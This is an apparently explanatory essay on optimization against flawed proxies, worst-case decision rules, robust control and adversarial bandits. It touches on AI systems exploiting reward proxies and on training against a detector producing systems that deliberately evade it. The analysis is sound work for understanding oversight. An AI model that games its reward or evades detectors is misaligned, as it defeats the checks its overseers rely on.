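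AI researchers use the term "nearest unblocked strategy" for what often happens after a patch. In Arbital's article of that name, a system ranks some behaviour X highest, and its designers add a penalty meant to rule X out. The system may then rank X′ highest, where X′ is the behaviour most like X that doesn't trigger the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that X′ may be just as dangerous.

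A search needs only a ranking of designs to get around a ban, so blind search can do it as well as AI systems that plan. Suppose the 100 best-scoring designs in a search all exploit the same flaw, and each scores one point less than the one above it. Banning the winner lowers the search's best score by one point and leaves 99 designs that exploit the flaw. Fixing the flaw itself, where possible, would take one patch instead of the 100 needed to ban the designs one at a time. Tao and his colleagues fixed the flaw itself when they replaced approximate checks with exact arithmetic. Ofria's first repair, varying the inputs to his test, only ruled out the particular trick his programs had been using.

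Blind search is well placed to find the nearest unblocked strategy because its population has already gathered around the blocked one. Suppose an exploit is a string of 100 letters, and a filter blocks only that exact string. Changing one letter gives 2,500 possible variants. If a tenth of them still work, the search needs about ten altered copies on average to get past the filter. A wider filter would take more foresight or luck to get past. For example, if it also blocked every string within five changes, the search would have to change at least six letters at once or cross a fitness valley of blocked strings.

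People disagree about how wide patches usually are. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* wrote that engineers who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches and to recognise when they should fix the model instead. But *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that, for goals such as human happiness, what people want is so complex that no short list of rules and no set of human-labelled examples is likely to exclude every bad way of meeting the goal. The problem would then return each time the system gained new options.

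### The search and what it produces

A search without foresight can still produce something that has foresight. Staňková and colleagues contrast a dog with a coyote. The dog runs straight at a squirrel and follows it in an arc to the nearest tree, where the squirrel escapes. Coyotes have learned that squirrels run for the nearest tree, so they run there and cut them off. Natural selection has no model of the defender, but it produced a brain that lets the coyote learn a simple one.

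People therefore have to judge a search and its products separately. The leader's advantage over cancer depends on both lacking foresight, since neither selection nor a cancer cell can anticipate the next drug. Selection among coyotes also lacks foresight, but the coyotes themselves have some. If a farmer sets the same trap every night, selection will over generations favor coyotes that avoid it, but individual coyotes may work out the trap within a week. A leader who counts on a slow, predictable response would be wrong about those individuals.

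The same division between the training process and the system it produces answers part of Pope's argument that the laws governing training are not "thinking back", since he granted that a misaligned system produced by training could be an adversary. The Go program that beat KataGo is a modest example. It could predict KataGo's moves, although the gradient descent that trained it could not. However, its model of KataGo came from the researchers, who gave it access to KataGo's network, and not from the search.

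Behaviour alone may not reveal whether a product has a model of the defender. Ofria's programs looked as if they knew about his test, and the plover looks as if it knows what the fox believes. One test is to change the defence in a way that neither the product nor its ancestors have met. A product with a fixed response will behave as before, as Ofria's programs did when they failed his altered test, and only later generations will improve. A product that can model the defender may adjust before it has failed, if it can observe the change. Failure is weaker evidence that a product has no such model, because a product with one can also misunderstand a new defence or choose to hide what it has noticed.

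Training an AI system against a detector may favour harmless-looking habits that the detector happens to miss. It may also favour systems that understand the detector and deliberately evade it.

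## Treating nature as an opponent when designing for the worst case

A designer often can't tell whether a search has produced something that understands his defences or something that merely gets past them, but he can prepare for the worst in either case. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the statistician Abraham Wald turned this approach into a general method by treating statistics as a game. An experimenter picks a rule for turning data into decisions, and nature "picks" the true probability distribution, which the experimenter doesn't know. These choices determine the risk, which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the cost of the experiments. The minimax rule is the decision rule whose highest possible risk is lowest.

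Wald recognized that the comparison with a game is imperfect, because "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk. But he thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" for an experimenter who doesn't know nature's choice to behave as if it did. He also showed that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is the best one for somebody who holds particular prior probabilities. He called these probabilities least favourable because the lowest risk the experimenter can achieve is greatest under them.

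### One table, three choices

Suppose a company uses an automated search to produce designs and must decide how strictly to check them. It doesn't know whether its scoring program has a serious flaw. The payoffs, in thousands of dollars, are invented:

| Checks | No flaw | Flaw | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Expected payoff if a flaw has a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 0 | 0 | 45 | 90 |
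| Moderate | 80 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 75 |
| Strict | 50 | 45 | 45 | 50 | 49.5 |

The maximin rule picks strict checks, whose worst payoff is highest. Expected value picks light checks, and would do so until the chance of a flaw passed 40 per cent. Minimax regret picks moderate checks. Regret is the difference between a payoff and the best payoff available in the same circumstances, so moderate checks have a regret of 100 − 80 = 20 if there is no flaw and 45 − 30 = 15 if there is one.

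The statistician Leonard Savage introduced this last rule, using the word "loss" for regret. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) uses the example of a ladder that may be defective to explain what is wrong with the original rule. Throwing the ladder away and buying another costs 1 unit whether or not it is defective. Using it gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. Someone who wants to make the worst possible payoff as good as it can be will throw the ladder away whatever a test shows, because no imperfect test rules out an injury.

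Suppose a test of the ladder is right 95 per cent of the time. If the ladder is defective, following the test loses 1.45 on average, which is worse than the certain loss of 1 from throwing the ladder away, so under maximin the test is not worth following. Under minimax regret it is worth following. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2 and using a defective one has a regret of 9, while following the test has an average regret of only 0.45 if the ladder is defective and 0.1 if it is sound.

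The two rules also imply different opponents. Under maximin, the least favourable prior for the company makes a flaw certain. Under minimax regret, it gives a flaw a 40 per cent chance, because that is where the company loses most by not knowing whether there is one. If the company can choose at random, picking light checks a tenth of the time and moderate checks otherwise limits its expected regret to 18, whether or not there is a flaw.

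### What each rule gives up

In *Games Against Nature*, the mathematician John Milnor (1951) compared such rules by the simple conditions they satisfy. He assumed that the decision maker knows nothing about the probabilities. Expected value can't be calculated without them, so the usual substitute, named after Laplace, treats every state of the world as equally likely. In the company's table, this rule favours moderate checks, which average 55.

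Each of the three rules breaks a condition that looks harmless:

| Rule | Change to the table | Choice before | Choice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Split "no flaw" into two cases with the same payoffs | Moderate | Light |
| Maximin | Add 60 to every payoff in the "flaw" column, as an insurer might | Strict | Moderate |
| Minimax regret | Add an option that pays 10 without a flaw and 90 with one | Moderate | Strict |

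The insurer's payment doesn't depend on how strictly the company checks, so it seems odd that the payment should affect the decision. In the last row, the company doesn't take the new option, but adding it changes which of the old options the company chooses.

Maximin is the only rule that satisfies Milnor's conditions if this sort of bonus is allowed to matter. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) outlines the proof. The conditions first imply that the order of an option's payoffs doesn't matter, then that only the highest and lowest payoffs do, and finally that only the lowest does.

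The final step relies on the condition that tossing a coin between two equally good options is never worse than either. Suppose there are 1,024 states and 1,024 options, each of which yields 1 in a different state and 0 in all the others. The options have the same highest and lowest payoffs, so they are equally good. Choosing among them with ten coin tosses gives an expected payoff of 1/1,024 in every state, and the condition implies that this is at least as good as any single option. With more states, this expected payoff can be as small as you like, so the possibility of getting 1 must be worth nothing.

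Puppe and Schlag add that this proof assumes the same payoffs can occur in every state. If everything a firm could earn in a recession is less than anything it could earn in a boom, maximin ranks the firm's options only by their recession payoffs. But a rule that ranks them only by their boom payoffs also satisfies Milnor's conditions, so the conditions no longer single out maximin.

In *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) proves that no rule can have all the attractive properties. Two options that yield (2, 1) and (1, 2) in two states are equally good if there is no reason to think either state more likely. If the second state is split into two identical ones, the options yield (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), and they are still equally good if splitting makes no difference. A third option that yields (2, 2, 1) is as good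 as (1, 2, 2), because the two differ only in the order of the states. It must therefore be as good as (2, 1, 1) too, although it yields more in the second state and no less in the others.

The choice of rule therefore depends on the purpose. TU Delft's lecture slides *Games Against Nature* (2010) recommend maximin to people responsible for health, security or safety, and minimax regret to elected officials, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

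### A guarantee instead of a belief

The usual objection to maximin is that nature gains nothing from our losses. In a zero-sum game, a careful player expects the worst because his opponent is trying to bring it about. Someone following maximin against nature would take a certain cent over an option that pays either nothing or a million dollars, which is sensible only if somebody will make sure the option pays nothing. Wiener rejected the assumption of a malicious nature for much the same reason.

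The reply is that the opponent is a device for proving guarantees. Strict checks bring the company at least 45 whether or not there is a flaw, and therefore also on average, whatever the chance of a flaw. Examining the worst case is enough to prove this, and nobody has to believe it will happen. Savage said it was a misunderstanding to read his own version of the rule as assuming that nature is "malevolently opposed" to the person deciding. He blamed the confusion on people who equated the theory with game theory.

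This supports the logic of the rule but doesn't make the guarantee worth what it costs. If the chance of a flaw is 10 per cent, a company earns 40.5 less on average with strict checks than with light ones. A company that often makes such decisions would lose a lot of money by insisting on the guarantee.

Selecting the best of many designs can justify planning for the worst case, because it can make a rare failure likely. Suppose one design in a million exploits a flaw, and those designs outscore all others. A company that picks a design at random will almost never pick one of them. If it scores ten million designs and keeps the best, the winner has about a 99.995 per cent chance of exploiting the flaw. Someone who includes this search when calculating expected value will then be as cautious as someone who assumes an adversary.

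### An opponent on a budget

There is a range of positions between trusting a model completely and assuming the worst, in which the imaginary opponent is penalized for the damage it does. Engineers developed this idea as robust control. Lyapunov's encyclopedia entry *Statistical game* credits Wald with the game between nature and a statistician, and an accompanying note describes a modern version of that game as central to H-infinity control, a branch of robust control. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent (2004), in *"Certainty Equivalence" and "Model Uncertainty"*, apply the idea to people who make decisions with an economic model they don't fully trust.

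In their version, random shocks move the economy from one period to the next. A "perverse nature" may add a distortion w to each shock, and w may depend on everything that has happened so far. The decision maker tries to raise his payoff, while nature chooses w to lower it, subject to a penalty proportional to w². If a shock follows a standard normal distribution, shifting its mean by w produces a KL divergence of w²/2 from the original model, so the penalty is proportional to the KL divergence.

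The worst distribution has a simple form. Let p(x) be the model's probability for outcome x, u(x) the decision maker's utility, and θ the price of one nat of divergence. Nature picks a distribution q to make the following as small as possible, where E with a subscript means the average under that distribution:

E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p)

Define q\*(x) = p(x) exp(−u(x)/θ)/Z, where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives

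E_q[u] + θ KL(q‖p) = θ KL(q‖q\*) − θ log Z

Nature can change only the first term on the right. That term is never negative and is zero when q = q\*, so q\* is the worst-case distribution. It multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor that grows exponentially as utility falls. The decision maker should compare options by the remaining value, −θ log Z.

For the company, with a 10 per cent chance of a flaw in its own model, the scores are:

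| Price θ | Light checks | Moderate checks | Strict checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (no distortion) | 90 | 75 | 49.5 |
| 50 | 75.3 | 72.1 | 49.5 |
| 20 | 44.9 | 65.0 | 49.4 |
| 5 | 11.5 | 41.5 | 49.2 |

As the penalty on distortion falls, the best choice moves from light checks to moderate and then to strict ones. Nature also distorts the odds more where it can do more harm. At θ = 20, it raises the chance of a flaw to 94 per cent against light checks, 58 per cent against moderate ones and 12 per cent against strict ones.

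Hansen and Sargent show that somebody who trusts his model entirely but dislikes risk in a particular way can make the same decisions as somebody who imagines an opponent. The formula −θ log Z appears in both cases. This supports the view that the opponent is only a device, since we can't tell from the decisions whether anybody imagined one.

### How much pessimism the data allow

Without some justification for the penalty θ, a cautious designer could set it as low as he liked. In work with Evan Anderson, Hansen and Sargent limited it using *detection-error probabilities*, which measure how often the best statistical test would confuse the original model with the distorted one, given as much data as the decision maker has. If the test would hardly ever confuse them, past data would have exposed the distortion, so the designer doesn't need to guard against it.

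At θ = 20, the company should choose moderate checks, and the worst-case chance of a flaw is 58 per cent instead of 10. With records of five past projects, the best test would confuse these two rates about 9 per cent of the time, and with 20 projects, less than 1 per cent of the time. A company that considers only distortions with an error probability of at least 5 per cent could therefore use θ = 20 after five projects but not after 20. For a shift in the mean of a bell curve, the largest shift that meets such a threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations.

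This limit works less well against selection than against chance, because the records cover only past projects. Suppose the company's 20 projects each chose the best of 1,000 designs, and it now plans to choose the best of a million. The old records may rule out a high rate of flaws in the smaller searches, but they provide almost no evidence about the larger one.

Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), distinguish two kinds of doubt. A decision maker may not know how much weight to give each model on a list, or may suspect that every model on the list is somewhat wrong. A company might list several possible rates of rounding errors but have no model in which the search crashes the scoring program, and weighting the list more carefully would not fix that omission.

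### When selection acts like a malevolent nature

The same mathematics describes selection on a proxy. Suppose a search starts from distribution p and moves to a distribution q that makes the average proxy score r as high as possible, less a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence. This is the usual arrangement when engineers train language models with a reward model. Repeating the argument with the signs reversed gives the two results side by side:

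- malevolent nature: q(x) is proportional to p(x) exp(−u(x)/θ)
- selection on a proxy: q(x) is proportional to p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

Blind selection and an enemy produce the same distribution only if r(x)/β and −u(x)/θ differ by the same constant for every x that p allows. The proxy r must therefore equal a constant minus (β/θ)u, so it rises linearly as true utility u falls. Blind selection then does exactly as much harm as an enemy with the same budget, although nothing in the selection process represents u.

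Partial agreement between u and r can also be measured. As selection gets stronger (as 1/β rises), the average of u changes at a rate equal to the covariance of u and r among the items currently selected. If u and r follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ, and u has standard deviation σ, then selection that uses D nats of divergence changes the average of u by ρσ√(2D). A malevolent nature using the same D nats lowers it by σ√(2D). Selection with a correlation of −0.6 therefore does 60 per cent of the harm that a malevolent nature could do, while a correlation of 0.6 raises the average of u by the same amount.

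Independent errors still never take the average of u below where it started, because the formula then splits into one factor for u and another for the error. (With heavy-tailed errors, the exponential factors add up to infinity and no best distribution exists, which is why the KL penalty can fail.)

Outside the bell curve, the covariance can change sign along the way. Suppose a language model writes ordinary answers 90 per cent of the time, with u = r = 5, and good answers almost all the rest of the time, with u = r = 8. One answer in 10,000 is an exploit with u = 0 and r = 12. The average true value is then:

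| Strength (1/β or 1/θ) | Selection on the proxy | Malevolent nature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 4.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At a strength of 1, selection helps because it has mostly replaced ordinary answers with good ones. By a strength of 3, its result is almost the same as the enemy's.

An optimizer without intent and an intelligent attacker end up choosing the same answer, because the answer with the highest proxy score is also the worst one. To decide whether to plan for an enemy, a designer should therefore compare the highest-scoring items they can find with the worst items possible.

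### The price of robustness

Even when some caution is justified, full protection may sacrifice more value than necessary. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim measured the difference in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). One of their examples is a knapsack problem, which involves choosing among 200 items to pack as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may differ from its estimate by up to 10 per cent.

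If the planner assumes that every item has its maximum weight, the value of the load falls by 5.5 per cent. Bertsimas and Sim instead let the planner choose a number Γ and guard against any Γ items being at their heaviest while the rest match their estimates. If the errors are independent and as likely to be positive as negative, the chance of exceeding the limit is at most about 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where n is the number of uncertain items. With Γ = 36.8 and n = 200, this bound is 0.57 per cent, and the value of the load falls by only 1.54 per cent.

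Independent errors mostly cancel out, so larger problems need proportionally less protection. To keep the chance of failure below about 1 per cent, a planner must guard against 34 items out of 200 being heavier than expected, 105 out of 2,000 or 234 out of 10,000. An opponent who could set the weights would make them all heavy at once, so the 1 per cent figure would no longer apply.

Selection can do similar damage without an opponent if the estimates are noisy. Suppose items weigh 25 kilograms on average, and that both the true weights and the measuring errors follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 2 kilograms. A planner who picks 100 items that appear to weigh 21 kilograms will get items that really weigh 23 on average, so the load is 200 kilograms heavier than he expects. If he had picked 100 items at random, the measuring errors would typically have added up to only about 20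 kilograms, because most would have cancelled out. They don't cancel here because items that appear unusually light tend to be ones whose weight was underestimated.

Planning for the worst would cover this, but a less drastic remedy is for the planner to add back half of any apparent lightness before choosing, since that half is error. This corrects for selection, so the remaining errors are balanced and the kind of protection Bertsimas and Sim describe works again.

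### Learning under chance and under attack

The *multi-armed bandit problem* gives another way to measure how much worse a player does against an opponent. A gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") and sees only the payoff of the one he plays. He has to divide his plays between learning which machine is best and using what he has learned. His regret is how much less he earns over T plays than he would have earned by always playing the best single machine.

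Suppose first that the machines pay out at random, one paying a dollar 60 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, any method that does well on all such problems must have a regret of at least about 4.9 log T dollars on this one, and that some methods achieve this bound. The gambler has to keep trying the worse machine in case his early results misled him, but less and less often.

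Now suppose an opponent sets the payoffs. If the gambler follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule can make the machine it selects pay nothing and the other machine pay a dollar on every play. The gambler earns nothing, while one of the machines would have earned at least T/2. He therefore has to choose partly at random. The algorithm Exp3, which Peter Auer and colleagues published in 2002, plays each machine with a probability that grows exponentially with the machine's estimated total payoff. To make up for the payoffs it doesn't observe, it divides each observed payoff by the probability of having played that machine. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of T, and no method can guarantee a slower rate.

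| Plays | Regret against chance, about 4.9 log T | Regret against an opponent, on the order of √(2T) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 45 | 141 |
| 1 million | 68 | 1,414 |
| 100 million | 90 | 14,142 |

The last column leaves out a constant factor, so the growth matters more than the exact figures. Increasing the number of plays a hundredfold adds about 23 dollars to the regret against chance and multiplies the regret against an opponent by ten.

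Random payoffs can cause nearly as much loss as payoffs chosen by an opponent if the machines are very similar. When their average payoffs differ by about 1/√T, T plays aren't enough to tell reliably which machine is better, and playing the wrong one every time loses about √T in total. The logarithmic bound on losses applies when the difference stays fixed as the number of plays grows.

### Opponents that react

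An *oblivious* opponent fixes all the payoffs before play begins. He may know the gambler's method but can't respond to the gambler's random choices. An *adaptive* opponent can let each payoff depend on what the gambler has already done, which doesn't require a mind. Resistant germs multiply because doctors have used drugs against them, so a doctor who treats them faces adaptive payoffs. But an oblivious opponent could have planned a mutation that spread before treatment began.

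Ordinary regret can be misleading when payoffs depend on earlier plays. Suppose the right machine pays a dollar on every play until the gambler tries the left machine, after which both pay nothing. A gambler who starts with the left machine has almost no regret by the usual measure, because neither machine would have paid him anything from the second play on. But he has earned nearly T dollars less than if he had always played the right machine. Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed *policy regret* in 2012 to count this loss. It compares the gambler's earnings with what he would have earned from a different sequence of plays, given how the opponent would have reacted to that sequence.

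"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" shows that no method can keep policy regret low against every adaptive opponent, since one wrong first move may be irreversible. Policy regret compares a player's losses with those of the best alternative, including how the opponent would have reacted to it. If the opponent reacts only to a fixed number of recent plays, the average policy regret per play can shrink towards zero. Adaptive therapy for cancer needs the same comparison, because today's dose changes which cells will be there to respond next month.

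A gambler who doesn't know whether chance or an opponent sets the payoffs can sometimes use one algorithm for both cases. *The Best of Both Worlds* (2012), by Sébastien Bubeck and Aleksandrs Slivkins, presents an algorithm that starts by assuming the payoffs are set by chance, checks whether they are consistent with that, and switches permanently to a defensive method if they aren't. Over T rounds, its regret grows with the square of log T if chance sets the payoffs and roughly with √T if an opponent does.

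Julian Zimmert and Yevgeny Seldin later found a method, Tsallis-INF, that needs no such check. Its probability of playing a machine is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the machine's estimated shortfall, whereas in Exp3 the probability falls exponentially. When chance sets the payouts, the probability of playing the worse machine after t plays shrinks in proportion to 1/t. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T is about log T, the total regret is logarithmic. The same method keeps regret to the order of √T against an oblivious opponent, so preparing for an opponent increases regret by at most a constant factor if none appears.

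That result doesn't fully extend to opponents who react. Auer and Chao-Kai Chiang proved in 2016 that no method with logarithmic regret when payoffs are random can also keep its expected regret near √T against every adaptive opponent, even by the ordinary measure. Bubeck and Slivkins's algorithm keeps it near √T, but its regret when payoffs are random is larger by the extra factor of log T.
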